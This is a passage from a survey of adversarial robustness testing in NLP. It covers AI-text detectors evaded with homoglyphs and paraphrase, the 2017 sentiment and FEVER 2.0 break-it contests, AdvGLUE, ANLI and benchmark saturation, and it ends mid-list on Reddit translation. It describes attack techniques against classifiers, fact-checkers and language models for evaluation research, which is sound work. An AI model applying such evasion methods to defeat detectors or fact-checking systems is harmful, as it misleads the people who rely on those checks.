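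Dugan and colleagues reject ROC-AUC because their data is imbalanced. But the ratio of machine to human texts doesn't itself change ROC-AUC, so the weakness in the table seems a better reason to avoid it.

Bevendorff and colleagues rate the breakers in the same series of contests by an inverse of C@1, averaged over all the detectors, so a high value means that the detectors often misclassified a breaker's texts. A breaker's set contains only machine texts, so a detector could score perfectly on it by flagging everything. The organisers therefore also report how the detectors classify human texts.

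### Choices that change a ranking

Even with an agreed formula, organisers must decide which results to combine. The CheckThat! contest averaged BODEGA scores over 15 combinations of five topics and three victim classifiers. The entry that came last overall, which relied on homoglyphs, had the best score against one of the fact-checking classifiers. Someone testing that classifier would have learned little from the overall ranking.

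BODEGA counts the queries an attack makes but neither limits them nor includes them in the score. Against one propaganda classifier, the leading entry in the contest scored 0.70 with an average of 593 queries per text, while another scored 0.68 with 96. Blocking users after 100 queries would probably have reversed that order. The overall winner did not report its query count.

Checking labels makes scores more meaningful, but the checks are uncertain too. In the same contest, one participant and one organiser judged each altered text, and a third person settled disagreements. The first two judges agreed at 0.52 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect. Przybyła and colleagues also checked only the fact-checking texts, where small changes matter most, so the results may not hold for other topics.

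Organisers must also choose between the average and the worst case. Dugan and colleagues tested two existing detectors, Binoculars and RADAR, on machine texts disguised in 11 ways. These are the shares they caught at a 5% false positive rate:

| Result | Binoculars | RADAR |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the disguises | 71.3% | 69.6% |
| Worst case (homoglyphs) | 37.7% | 59.3% |
| Paraphrasing | 80.3% | 67.3% |

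Binoculars is slightly better on average, but RADAR is much better in the worst case. The worst case is the better guide when an attacker can choose any disguise. The average is more useful when the mix of disguises is fairly stable and the average is weighted to match it. A plain average treats all 11 disguises as equally common. If most people paraphrase, Binoculars is the better choice.

A worst-case score may depend on a flaw that is easy to fix. For example, software can turn many homoglyphs back into ordinary letters before the text reaches the detector. In this comparison, RADAR would still rank above Binoculars without homoglyphs, with a lowest result of 66.1% against 43.5%.

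A system's worst result in a table reflects only the attacks that someone tried, each measured separately. Suppose three attacks each succeed on 30 of 100 texts, with no overlap. The average and highest success rates are both 30%, but an attacker who can try all three on every text will succeed on 90 texts.

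## What happened when teams tried to break each other's systems?

Teams attacked each other's systems in the 2017 contest on film reviews and the 2019 contest on fact-checking. Those systems are far behind today's models, so their scores are now only of historical interest. The contests still show how hard it is to tell whether a low score comes from a weak system or from a hard or badly labelled test.

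### Film reviews in 2017

Six systems took part. The researcher Kyunghyun Cho entered a deliberately naive system called Strawman, which looked only at single words and two-word phrases. The University of Melbourne entered two neural networks, one trained on whole sentences and the other on phrases. The organisers added three more, the most elaborate of which came from Stanford and worked out the sentiment of a sentence phrase by phrase, following its grammar.

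Four breaker teams then wrote pairs of original and altered sentences. The organisers called these "minimal pairs", because if a system gets only one sentence right, a small change shows what it can't handle. Ettinger and colleagues report these results:

| System | Average F1 | Pairs that broke it |
|---|---|---|
| Strawman | 0.528 | 25.4% |
| Melbourne, trained on phrases | 0.518 | 24.4% |
| Organisers' word-counting system | 0.510 | 24.7% |
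| Melbourne, trained on sentences | 0.490 | 28.6% |
| Oxford neural network | 0.483 | 25.1% |
| Stanford grammar-based network | 0.457 | 26.0% |

Strawman, the naive system, had the best F1, and the system that followed grammar had the worst, so greater sophistication had no visible benefit. But the differences in F1 were small, and three systems broke less often than Strawman.

In one published pair of sentences, the original review praises a director who "forges moments of staggering emotional power". The team from Utrecht University changed "power" to "pain". The sentence is still favourable, since a film can earn praise for conveying pain. Strawman and the organisers' word-counting system labelled the original favourable and the edited version unfavourable, while both Melbourne networks and the Oxford one labelled both versions correctly. Stanford's system labelled both versions unfavourable,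 and under the contest's rules, being wrong on both did not count as a break.

A team from Ohio State University took a review that calls a film a "bizarre (and sometimes repulsive) exercise" and "a little too willing" to indulge itself. The team changed the second phrase to "just willing enough" and labelled the result favourable. All six systems labelled both versions unfavourable, so the pair broke all of them. Ettinger and colleagues conclude that none of the systems could recognise the positive effect of the new phrase. But the altered sentence still calls the film bizarre and sometimes repulsive, so some readers might agree with the systems. The organisers also found some of the breakers' labels questionable.

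Breakers also earned credit for a "break" when a system misjudged the original sentence but got the altered one right. This happened with two systems on another Utrecht pair, in which "hilarious" replaced "unnerving" in a description of a performer.

Teams that wrote their pairs by hand did best. Utrecht scored 31.17 and Ohio State 28.66 on the breaker score, which gives more credit for breaking accurate systems. Both teams used grammar, context and world knowledge. Melbourne scored 19.28 with a program that learned by trial and error which words to change, and VTeX scored 7.48 with its neural rewrites. People checked or selected the output in both cases.

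Melbourne's program did about as well as the hand-written pairs against one system, the sentence-trained network that Melbourne had also built. The program may have been especially well suited to that target. Four teams are too few to show whether people or programs are better at breaking systems.

Most successful pairs broke several systems at once, which suggests a gap in the training data or methods of the time more than a flaw in any one design. A majority vote among several systems would therefore probably have given little protection. The published examples understate the overlap because the organisers looked for pairs that some systems could handle and others could not.

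### Fact-checking in 2019

In the 2019 contest, FEVER 2.0, systems checked claims against Wikipedia and usually had to find the right evidence as well as the right answer. Thorne and colleagues list each system's score on ordinary claims and its resilience, the weighted average of its scores on the breakers' claims:

| System | Ordinary score | Rank | Resilience | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOMLIN | 68.46% | 1 | 35.82% | 3 |
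| CUNLP | 67.08% | 2 | 32.92% | 4 |
| UNC | 64.21% | 3 | 30.47% | 5 |
| UCLMR | 62.52% | 4 | 35.83% | 2 |
| Athene | 61.58% | 5 | 25.35% | 6 |
| GPLSI | 58.07% | 6 | 19.63% | 7 |
| Papelo | 57.36% | 7 | 37.31% | 1 |
| Baseline | 27.45% | 8 | 11.06% | 8 |

Papelo rose from seventh place to first. The top three systems' resilience scores are within 1.5 points of each other, so their exact order means little, but Papelo clearly lost much less than the others.

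Papelo's system may have ranked high because it often answered "not enough information". In their companion study, Thorne and colleagues found that it mostly gave this answer when they reworded claims. The answer needs no evidence, so a system that gives it whenever its search fails will sometimes get credit. If the blind test divided claims equally among the three answers, as the breakers' submissions had to, a program that always answered "not enough information" would have scored about 33%, higher than five of the eight systems scored.

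### Which claims caused the errors?

Columbia University's CUNLP team built a system and attacked the others. *DeSePtion* (Hidey, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2020) describes how the team wrote 1,000 claims meant to resemble those that human fact-checkers face.

Some of the team's claims needed evidence from more than one page. For example, it took the true claim that *The Nice Guys* is a 2016 action comedy and added that the film's director was a Danish screenwriter known for *Lethal Weapon*. A system has to find the director's name on the film's page and then check his nationality on another.

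Claims that took several steps to check and involved dates were harder still. One was that the first governor of the Indiana Territory lived to see it become a state. To check it, a system has to identify the governor as William Henry Harrison, find that Indiana became a state in 1816 and that Harrison died in 1841, and compare the dates.

A team called TMLab used a language model based on GPT-2 to write claims from pairs of linked Wikipedia pages, and people then labelled the claims and added the evidence. The team also paraphrased Wikipedia sentences using words borrowed from unrelated texts. A third team, listed as NbAuzDrLqg, wrote claims comparing the sizes of regions, which required reasoning such as "A is larger than B, and B is larger than C, so A is larger than C".

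The averages below cover all eight systems and include only claims that the organisers judged valid:

| Type of claim | Claims | Right answer | Right answer and evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several steps | 130 | 51.6% | 31.5% |
| Date arithmetic ("in 2001" becomes "4 years before 2005") | 94 | 34.2% | 27.5% |
| Word replacement ("leader" becomes "chief") | 71 | 29.1% | 28.9% |
| Two claims joined together | 50 | 42.5% | 38.3% |
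| Written by a language model | 44 | 40.6% | 38.1% |
| Size comparison | 38 | 16.1% | 0% |
| Several steps with dates | 24 | 24.5% | 8.3% |
| Paraphrase | 9 | 43.1% | 0% |

The systems scored zero on paraphrases and size comparisons because none gave the right answer together with the right evidence. On the paraphrases, the borrowed words seem to have misled the search for evidence. The eight systems got about 31 of their 72 answers to the nine paraphrases right. Picking one of three answers at random would get about 24 right, so even the correct answers are weak evidence of understanding. On size comparisons, the systems did much worse than random guessing.

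Some systems may have found useful evidence despite the score of zero, because the people who marked the evidence for each claim might have missed other passages that would also have settled it. Nine paraphrases are too few to show how well these systems would have handled paraphrases in general.

TMLab's claims had the highest potency, a measure that combines the errors caused with the share of valid claims. They scored 66.83%, compared with 55.79% for CUNLP, 51.54% for NbAuzDrLqg and 49.68% for the organisers' simple rewriting rules. Unlike in 2017, the top team used a program to write many of its claims, though it still relied on people for the labels and evidence. TMLab had 79 claims in the blind test and CUNLP had 501, so CUNLP's score is based on much more data.

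### One team repairs its system

CUNLP, the only team in the repair round, improved the search for evidence across several pages and trained the system to update its answer after each new piece of evidence. The team also added simple rules for dates. If a claim says that Latvia was a Soviet republic "3 years after 2009", the rules convert the phrase to 2012 and compare it with 1991, when the Soviet Union dissolved.

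The repair raised the system's resilience by 3.69 points to 36.61%, enough for second place, and its score on normal claims by 1.72 points to 68.80%.

Hidey and colleagues also measured the change on the half of their own claims that fixers could study. The scores count an answer only if the evidence is right where the answer needs any:

| Type of claim | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
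| Unverifiable detail added | 48.0% | 80.0% |
| Two claims joined together | 17.0% | 40.7% |
| Date arithmetic | 27.5% | 42.3% |
| Ambiguous name | 58.3% | 70.8% |
| Word replacement | 25.0% | 26.2% |
| Several steps | 19.8% | 17.4% |
| Several steps with dates | 0% | 0% |

The date rules worked on claims that fitted one of their patterns, but they did not let the system reason about time in general. One claim was that the most valuable player of the 1976 Canada Cup was born before the tournament was first held. The repaired system found the pages on the player, Bobby Orr, and on the tournament, but it could not work out that Orr's birth year, 1948, came before 1976.

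The repaired system had a similar problem with multi-step claims. It found the right evidence for 45% of them, up from 29%, but its share of right answers fell from 56% to 34%. The old system had evidently given many correct answers without the evidence to justify them. Hidey and colleagues suspect that the repaired system had learned patterns in the claims rather than how the claims relate to the evidence.

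The repair added 7.2 points across all the breakers' claims that fixers could study, about twice the gain on the blind half, so some of the improvement was probably specific to claims the team had seen. The blind half contained the same types of attack, so the contest did not test the repaired system against a new type. Hidey and colleagues acknowledge that a system built like theirs may need a separate repair for each type of attack.

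### Were the systems fooled, or were the claims harder?

On average, the eight systems scored 58% on ordinary claims and 29% on the breakers' claims. Many of the breakers' claims were simply harder, so clever attacks don't explain the whole difference.

About 83% of the ordinary claims that Wikipedia could support or refute needed only one piece of evidence. Before the contest, the Columbia researchers had found that an earlier system of theirs retrieved all the evidence for 86% of claims that needed one sentence, 17% of those that needed two, and 3% of those that needed more. A breaker who wrote claims that took two steps to check could therefore expect many failures without tricking the system, and an honest user who asked the same kind of question would have had the same trouble.

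Researchers can isolate vulnerability by rewording a claim without changing the facts a system has to check. Thorne and colleagues did this in the companion study with rules that rearranged or negated existing claims. For example, a false claim that Phillip D'Antoni directed the film *Bullitt* became "There is a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni called Bullitt", which is also false. Another rule added "not", which made the claim true based on the same evidence.

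These small changes lowered Papelo's score from 73.9% to 56.4%, UNC's from 68.8% to 48.9%, UCLMR's from 67.4% to 45.3% and Athene's from 62.8% to 31.5%. Athene's system labelled most of the reworded claims "supported", including false ones. A few of the reworded claims were faulty, but they can explain only a small part of the drop in scores.

Thorne and colleagues also gave two simpler models the correct evidence, so the models did not have to search for it. Rewording the claims still lowered one model's accuracy from 82% to 63% and the other's from 84% to 61%. Both models had trouble comparing the reworded claims with the evidence.

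The 2019 systems were therefore vulnerable to changes in wording that would give people little trouble. The contest results for multi-step claims and size comparisons don't support the same conclusion, because there were no equally complicated claims written without the intent to fool the systems to compare them with.

### What has happened to these weaknesses since?

The FEVER workshop has since moved from invented claims based on Wikipedia to real claims that professional fact-checkers have examined. Its contests from 2024 to 2026 tested some of the same skills but had no breaker teams, so they didn't measure how a system performs against an opponent who studies it and adapts.

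In *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*, Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues (2024) report that the winning system, which used GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, scored 63%, against 11% for the baseline. As in 2019, an answer counted only if the evidence for it was good enough.

Claims that needed more evidence were still harder in 2024. The average match with the reference evidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.31 for claims with one piece of evidence to 0.20 for those with three or more. Searching in several rounds helped Malon, who entered as Papelo and had a language model read the evidence found so far, then write a follow-up question about what was missing. Compared with asking all the questions at once, this raised the share of right answers by 4.5 percentage points and the contest score by 15.5, so most of the benefit came from better evidence.

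There are two reasons to treat the winning score with some caution. For some claims, the documents the organisers supplied included articles in which fact-checkers had already given the answer. The organisers also scored evidence mainly by how much wording it shared with the reference evidence, and this measure barely correlated with human ratings. In one case, evidence that contradicted the reference figures still scored highly because it used similar words.

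By 2024, Papelo had also reversed its approach to uncertainty. In 2019, "not enough evidence" was the correct answer for a third of the breakers' claims, and falling back on it probably helped the team to first place. In 2024, it was correct for only about one claim in ten, and language models chose it too often, so Papelo stopped its system from giving that answer. Both strategies suited the mix of claims in the test, and neither shows that a system can detect when it has too little evidence.

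Numerical claims remained difficult in the next contest, which limited teams to models that could run on a single graphics card. Akhtar, Aly and colleagues (2025), in *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*, found that systems averaged 16% on numerical claims and 30% on claims about events or properties. The winner scored 17% on numerical claims, 40% on events and properties, and 33% overall. The 2024 winner had scored 58% on numerical claims and 64% on events and properties.

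This does not mean that fact-checking systems got worse, because the 2025 entrants had to use smaller models and work within a minute per claim, and the organisers judged evidence more strictly. Akhtar and colleagues think the new scoring probably contributed to the wider gap on numerical claims. That category also covers much more than dates, so it is only roughly comparable to the 2019 date arithmetic. *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (Struß, Schellhammer and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate contest on numerical and temporal claims, which now also has a reasoning component.

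The newer FEVER contests place most of the adversarial material in the evidence rather than in the claims. Organisers change names, dates and events in a claim, search the web for the altered version and add the results to the documents systems must search. A system may then find a page that looks relevant but concerns the wrong person or year. These misleading pages resemble the distracting sentences of 2017, except that they are real.

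Cao, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task*, used such misleading pages in a contest on claims that combine text with images. The best of six teams scored 54.6%, against 11.4% for the baseline, so its system could often find adequate evidence despite these pages. The overall score does not separate mistakes caused by the misleading pages from other mistakes. It also can't be compared directly with the 2025 result, because this contest had different claims and a lower threshold for adequate evidence.

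Attackers now have more options than the breakers used in 2019. The 2025 survey *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* describes attacks that alter or invent the evidence as well as the claim, and concludes that existing systems remain vulnerable. Early research concentrated on typos, synonyms and other surface changes, but *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems* (2026) finds that rewriting claims with persuasion techniques is also a powerful attack.

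## Do benchmarks built to fool models stay hard?

The breakers of 2017 and 2019 wrote their texts for a single event. Other researchers have collected texts that fool models into benchmarks that anyone can run on later systems. In some of these benchmarks, programs generate the attacks and people remove the faulty ones, while in others, people write texts to fool a working model. Newer models do much better on most of these benchmarks. Where scores remain low, it is sometimes because the official answers are doubtful.

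Many of the benchmarks use natural language inference (NLI), in which a system reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise supports the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "The bridge opened in 1932 after eight years of building work" supports "Building began in the 1920s". The task resembles the fact-checking in FEVER, except that the system does not have to search for evidence.

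### Attacks made by machine

GLUE is a collection of English language tasks on which several models scored above 90% by 2021. That year, *Adversarial GLUE*, by Wang, Xu and colleagues, applied 14 attack methods to five of the tasks: one on judging sentiment, one on spotting duplicate questions and three on different forms of inference. Five of the methods change words, three rewrite sentences, two add distracting text and four come from existing collections that people wrote or designed. The resulting benchmark, AdvGLUE, has 4,978 hidden test items.

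In one item, a system must decide whether a sentence gives the population of the Dutch Republic before an emigration. The correct answer is "no". One attack split the word "huge" into "hu ge", and another added a meaningless web link to the question. Either change alone made the models answer "yes".

The machine-made attacks on words and sentence structure went through several checks:

1. A program altered GLUE texts until it fooled one of three target models: BERT, RoBERTa or a group of RoBERTa models voting together.
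2. Software kept an altered text only if it also fooled the other two targets.
3. Software discarded word-level attacks that had changed more than 15% of the words. Among rewritten sentences, it kept those closest in meaning to the originals.
4. Five crowdworkers labelled each remaining text. They had qualified by getting at least 85% of a set of ordinary examples right.
5. A text entered the benchmark only if at least four of the five agreed and their answer matched the original one.

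Few attacks survived. These are averages over eight methods:

| Task | Attacks that fooled the target | Attacks that also passed the checks |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 63.5% | 6.5% |
| Inference (MNLI) | 65.5% | 3.8% |
| Inference (RTE) | 71.4% | 6.9% |
| Does the sentence answer the question? (QNLI) | 64.3% | 3.9% |
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 42.3% | 2.0% |

Wang and colleagues' main finding is that only about 10% of the machine-made attacks kept their label according to at least four of five annotators. They conclude that the other 90% either changed the meaning or misled people too, but their own breakdown suggests that fewer than 90% did so. Software removed 60% to 80% of the attacks before any crowdworker saw them, often because they did not fool all three target models. Of the remainder, 30% to 40% failed because annotators disagreed, and 20% to 30% because the annotators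 agreed on a different answer.

Suppose 1,000 attacks fool their target and software removes 700. If annotators then reject 35% of the remaining 300 because they disagree on the answer, and 25% because the attack changed the correct answer, 120 are left. The annotators have rejected 60% of the attacks they read, while the software and annotators together have removed about 90% of the original 1,000. A 60% rejection rate is still far too high to use the attacks unchecked, because the test would often mark a system wrong for giving the answer most readers would give.

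A larger share of misspellings than synonyms passed the checks. On MNLI, the success rate fell from 69% to 8.9% for the misspelling attack and from 62% to 1.6% for one synonym attack. A reader can usually work out a misspelt word, but a near-synonym may change the sentence's meaning.

The models of 2021 did badly on what was left:

| Model | GLUE | AdvGLUE |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 92.7 | 60.9 |
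| ALBERT | 91.9 | 59.2 |
| T5 | 90.4 | 56.8 |
| RoBERTa | 91.4 | 50.2 |
| ELECTRA | 93.2 | 41.7 |
| BERT | 85.8 | 33.7 |

ELECTRA had the best score on ordinary input but the second-worst on adversarial input. Text written by people was generally harder than text generated by programs. DeBERTa, for example, got 75% on misspellings but only 23% on items that people had written to fool an inference model. Special training helped little. One method raised RoBERTa's score by 3.5 points, and another lowered it by about 4.

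### What newer models score on AdvGLUE

*Adversarial GLUE* attacked models that are now obsolete. An extension, AdvGLUE++, aimed the five word-level attacks at three early chat models, Alpaca-7B, Vicuna-13B and StableVicuna-13B. *aiXamine* (2025), which describes a platform for testing the safety and security of language models, reports results on both benchmarks. The figures below average its scores over the five tasks:

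| Model | AdvGLUE | AdvGLUE++ |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 76.8% | 57.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 75.6% | 55.8% |
| Grok 3 | 74.8% | 55.2% |
| Fanar-7B | 71.9% | 48.9% |
| GPT-4o | 71.1% | 54.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.3% | 46.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 29.4% | 16.2% |

The best of these AdvGLUE scores is 16 points above the best of 2021, but the 2025 test used 576 examples instead of the hidden test set. Wang and colleagues had published a sample of AdvGLUE in 2021, so the newer models may have seen such examples in training. On the other hand, the older models had trained on thousands of examples of each task, while the newer ones received only a short instruction.

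Some of the scores probably measure something other than resistance to attack. Random guessing would average about 47%, because one task has three possible answers and the others have two. Qwen2.5-14B scored far below that, and below the smaller Qwen2.5-7B. Two models trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning scored 0% on one or more tasks, probably because they didn't give their answers in the required format, which counts as an error.

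On RTE, one of the inference tasks, the four large commercial models scored between 88% and 91%. Wang and colleagues found that a single annotator agreed with the majority on 92% of the machine-made RTE items, so there is little room for improvement. (That 92% flatters people somewhat, because the benchmark kept only items on which at least four of five annotators had agreed.)

The same four models scored only 64% to 80% on sentiment, normally an easy task. Doubtful labels may be part of the reason. One example in *aiXamine* begins "This casting travesty transcends our preconceived vision of the holy republic". A reader could call that favourable because of "transcends" or unfavourable because of "travesty".

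AdvGLUE++ probably has a bigger problem of this kind. The four models that got about nine in ten RTE items right on AdvGLUE got only 43% to 48% right on AdvGLUE++, slightly worse than chance. The newer attacks may be much stronger, but *aiXamine* mentions no human check of the 38,054 items, and earlier attacks of the same types often changed the right answer. If that happened here too, some correct answers were marked wrong. A score of 55% on AdvGLUE++ therefore doesn't prove that word changes defeat a model almost half the time.

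Another successor, PromptBench, attacks the instruction instead of the text the model has to judge. An attacker might misspell a word in "Decide whether this review is positive or negative" and leave the review alone. According to the survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), PromptBench alters characters, words, sentences and meaning, and combines the altered instructions with existing benchmarks such as GLUE and SQuAD. Varying the instruction reflects ordinary use, because people word the same request in many ways.

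### People writing against a live model

Crowdworkers who write test items without trying to fool a model tend to leave clues to the answers. *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?* (Boufouss, Pommeret and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment on SNLI, a large inference benchmark. A simple classifier that read only the hypothesis, not the premise, got 67% right, compared with about 33% for guessing. Certain words, such as negations, had become associated with certain answers.

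Adversarial NLI, or ANLI, which Yixin Nie and colleagues released in 2020, was an attempt to get rid of these clues. Its writers worked in a loop:

1. A writer received a premise and a target answer, such as "contradiction", and wrote a hypothesis to match.
2. The model answered immediately. If it was right, the writer could try again.
3. If it was wrong, other people checked whether the writer's answer was correct.
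4. The researchers added the new examples to the training data and trained a stronger model.
5. Writers then started again with the stronger model as their opponent.

Examples with obvious clues are of little use in this loop, because a model that has learned those clues will answer correctly. The first two of ANLI's three rounds take their premises from Wikipedia, and the third adds other kinds of text. Boufouss and colleagues note that the right answer often depends on a detail such as a date, a number or a comparison.

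Dynabench, a website that researchers at Facebook and several universities introduced in 2021, made such loops available for several tasks. The DADC Workshop used it for its 2022 shared task on question answering, which had three tracks:

- **Better annotators:** Teams had three weeks in May to write their 100 official questions. The winner was the team with the highest validated model error rate, which is the share of questions that fooled the model and passed an expert's check.
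- **Better training data:** The organisers trained five copies of a model on each team's 10,000 examples, with different random starting points, and took the median score of the best three.
- **Better models:** Teams competed with their own question-answering models.

The questions from the first track became test material for the other two. Writers had to explain why each successful question fooled the model, and two such questions about the same passage could not have the same answer. These rules discouraged them from exploiting the same weakness repeatedly. Writers could also object if the website wrongly counted the model's answer as correct.

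A team called longhorns won the first track with a model error rate of 62%. Its members approached the task as linguists and systematically tried different types of question before writing their official ones. The error rate therefore reflects what skilled people could achieve after practising on the same model.

Eric Wallace, Jordan Boyd-Graber and colleagues at the University of Maryland took a similar approach to trivia. In 2019, they built a writing tool for quiz bowl, a competition in which each question starts with obscure clues and ends with easy ones. As a writer types, the tool displays the machine's guesses and highlights the words that led to them, so the writer can reword the clue. Instead of naming *Hamlet*, a question might refer to the writer who put a skull in a Danish prince's hand.

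The researchers then held live matches between people and machines. Human players found the questions ordinary, but the machines regularly got them wrong. The comparison with people matters because machines also fail on questions that nobody can answer. A Maryland-led group later built this comparison into a measure called AdvScore, which uses answers from both people and models to estimate whether a dataset is still harder for machines than for people. The group applied it to models from 2020 to 2024, since a question that only machines got wrong in 2020 may no longer be difficult for them.

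### Is a question that fooled one model a fair test?

Suppose two models each get 80 of 100 questions right, and their mistakes are unrelated. If a researcher keeps only the 20 questions the first model got wrong, the first scores zero on the new test and the second scores about 80%. The new test makes the second model look far better, even though the two were equally accurate on the original questions.

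Samuel Bowman and George Dahl objected more broadly in 2021 that collecting items a model gets wrong does not fix the main faults of language benchmarks and can obscure the abilities researchers want to measure. Such a test leaves out abilities the model already has, even if they matter for the task.

Jason Phang and colleagues removed easy items from existing test sets that year, using 18 different models to decide which items were easy. Filtering with stronger models produced harder tests. But the ranking of the systems changed with the model used for filtering, and filtering tended to keep items on which human annotators disagreed. In smaller experiments on ANLI and a question-answering dataset, the model that the item writers had tried to fool was put at the greatest disadvantage.

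Published ANLI scores fit this pattern. Writers tried to fool BERT in the first round and RoBERTa models in the other two. After training on ANLI, RoBERTa-large scored about 74% on the first round and 48.9% on the second, a drop of 25 points. Boufouss and colleagues' small 2026 model scored 16 points below RoBERTa-large on the first round but almost the same on the others, so it dropped by only about 10 points. The best scores in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2023) fell from 66.0% to 53.5%, or 12.5 points.

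The second round seems harder for all the models, but especially for the type it was designed to defeat. The comparison is rough because the models differed in training as well as design. Still, RoBERTa's scores on the later rounds are a poor guide to how it compares with other models.

AdvGLUE reduces the problem by requiring each attack to fool three target models. ELECTRA was not a target but still scored lower than RoBERTa, so the attacks clearly also worked on a model that was not used to create them. But the three targets came from two closely related families, and a very different model might have an advantage.

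In 2022, Eric Wallace and colleagues partly answered the critics by arguing that earlier studies had stopped after one to three rounds, too few to cover many kinds of difficulty. They collected 20 rounds of inference examples, both with and without a model to fool. Models trained on the adversarial examples made 26% fewer errors on an expert-written test than models trained on the other examples. The adversarial examples were also more varied and had fewer clues that gave away the answers.

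The experiment shows that writing examples to fool a model can produce useful training data if the process goes on long enough. It used only a small set of premises, so the benefit may differ on a wider range of text. It also does little to answer the objection that such tests are unfair, because the researchers measured the benefit on a test written by experts, not on questions selected for fooling a model. A fairer benchmark could have people write questions against several unrelated models, replace those models regularly, and include questions that none of them got wrong.

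### Which tests are still hard?

Gupta and colleagues tested more than 20 models to find out whether larger and newer ones had overcome the old weaknesses. They trained 19 of them on standard datasets, with sizes from 60 million to 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The results for models that did well on ordinary test data were very uneven:

| Challenge | Best score |
|---|---|
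| Film reviews with small edits that reverse the sentiment | 95.7% |
| Inference with single-word changes (Breaking NLI) | 97.9% |
| Distracting sentences from 2017 | 84–85% |
| ANLI, first round | 66.0% |
| ANLI, third round | 49.6% |

By 2023, models had therefore nearly solved sentiment analysis, at least on these tests. They also handled the distracting sentences much better than the sixteen systems of 2017, which had averaged only 36% on them. ANLI was still hard for models trained on other inference data.

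Gupta and colleagues also used CheckList, a set of simple tests for particular skills, such as understanding negation or the order of events. Every model they trained to recognise duplicate questions scored above 89% on ordinary data. But on CheckList one of them averaged 51%, and no model reached 95% on even half of the individual tests. Larger models generally did better, though the gains levelled off, and on some tests a larger version of the same model did at least 10 points worse.

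Another experiment used contrast sets, which are groups of almost identical items with different right answers. A model gets credit only if it answers every item in the group correctly. An 11-billion-parameter model did much worse by this standard than on single items, and asking it to explain its reasoning rarely helped. The 2026 *Humanity's First Exam* uses a similar rule, which also gives a noticeably lower score than counting single answers.

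They also concluded that some automatic attacks are easy to thwart and that researchers had exaggerated the attacks' success. A model may therefore do well against a standard attack program without being robust.

Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Inference*, tested six models, the largest of which was Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. None scored above 70% on the third round of ANLI, even with worked examples in the prompt. These models are now old, and they were base models, trained to predict text but not to follow instructions or reason through a problem, so the result probably underestimates what the technology could do even then.

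On MNLI, an ordinary inference benchmark, Madaan and colleagues read 40 of the largest model's answers and found some ambiguity in every case. In one case marked wrong, 31 of 100 people gave the same answer as the model. Few of its apparent mistakes were clear errors, so a model can score well below 100% and still be close to the best achievable score. Researchers have not collected 100 opinions per item for ANLI, and it is unclear how much of the gap on that benchmark comes from disagreement among people.

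ANLI is still used as a difficult test for small models. Boufouss and colleagues trained two versions of a model with 0.8 billion parameters. One took the original sentences as input, and the other took only lists of simple facts extracted from them, so that a person could trace each decision. The fact-based version scored 48.0% on ANLI's second round and 44.9% on its third. The sentence-based version scored 9 to 14 points higher on ANLI, which would put it above RoBERTa-large on both rounds. On SNLI, an easier benchmark, both versions scored about 90%, less than two points apart. Extracting the facts therefore lost detail that mattered on ANLI but had little effect on SNLI scores.

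These results don't show whether the best models of late 2026 have solved ANLI. Madaan and colleagues found that GPT-3, from 2020, was the last major language model whose release paper included a natural language inference score. The low scores that researchers still quote come from small or old models, so they aren't good evidence about current ones.

Benchmarks of every kind lose their value as models improve. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 text benchmarks and classed 29 as highly saturated, meaning that they could no longer reliably separate the leading models. Their index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with the amount of random error to be expected:

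*saturation = exp(−(gap ÷ expected error)²)*

A saturation value near 1 means that the leading models are too close to tell apart, and 0.7 or more counts as high. The formula uses the square root of a test's number of items, so that very large benchmarks don't dominate. In the 2025 AdvGLUE results, the five best averages range from 71.1% to 76.8%, a gap of 5.7 points. Counting the test's 576 items as 24 gives an expected error of 12.6 points and a saturation of 0.82, but counting all 576 would reduce the error to 2.6 points and the saturation to below 0.01.

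Akhtar and colleagues found that changing this setting moved most benchmarks into a different category, though their order stayed much the same. The figure of 29 out of 60 is therefore less reliable than the comparison between types of benchmark. Saturation tended to be higher in older benchmarks and lower in those with more test items. Keeping the test data secret made no visible difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had secret test data.

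One study suggests that regular updates and adversarial collection, as on Dynabench, could keep a benchmark useful for longer. It found that expert-built benchmarks held up better than crowdsourced ones of similar age. Its evidence for adversarial collection is weaker, because it did not compare adversarial benchmarks with otherwise similar ones of the same age.

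## Do systems fail on messy or reworded input that nobody meant as an attack?

Benchmarks such as AdvGLUE consist largely of text that researchers kept because models got it wrong. Most people who use a language system aren't trying to fool it, but they misspell words, mix languages and ask the same question in different ways. Several shared tasks have tested how well systems handle such input.

### Chance and search

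Organisers can test systems against accidental changes and deliberate attacks in much the same way, by altering a text and comparing the system's output before and after. Some of the same alterations can be used in both kinds of test. Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, gave models prompts with typing errors, stray formatting marks, and invisible or look-alike characters. An attacker could use all of these, but in this study a program applied them at random.

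Accidental noise follows a distribution, in which some mistakes are common and others rare, while an attacker searches for the worst case. A filter can therefore be fairly reliable for ordinary users and still be easy to attack. Suppose 5% of the possible typos in a message would make a filter misclassify it. A random typo has a 1 in 20 chance of causing an error, but an attacker who tries 50 typos has about a 92% chance of finding at least one that works, if their effects are independent.

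### Translating Reddit comments

WMT, an annual conference on machine translation, held robustness tasks in 2019 and 2020. In the first, teams translated comments from the discussion site Reddit between English and French or between English and Japanese. Li, Michel and colleagues (2019), in *Findings of the First Shared Task on Machine Translation Robustness*, give examples of what makes such comments difficult:

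- spelling mistakes, such as "recieve"
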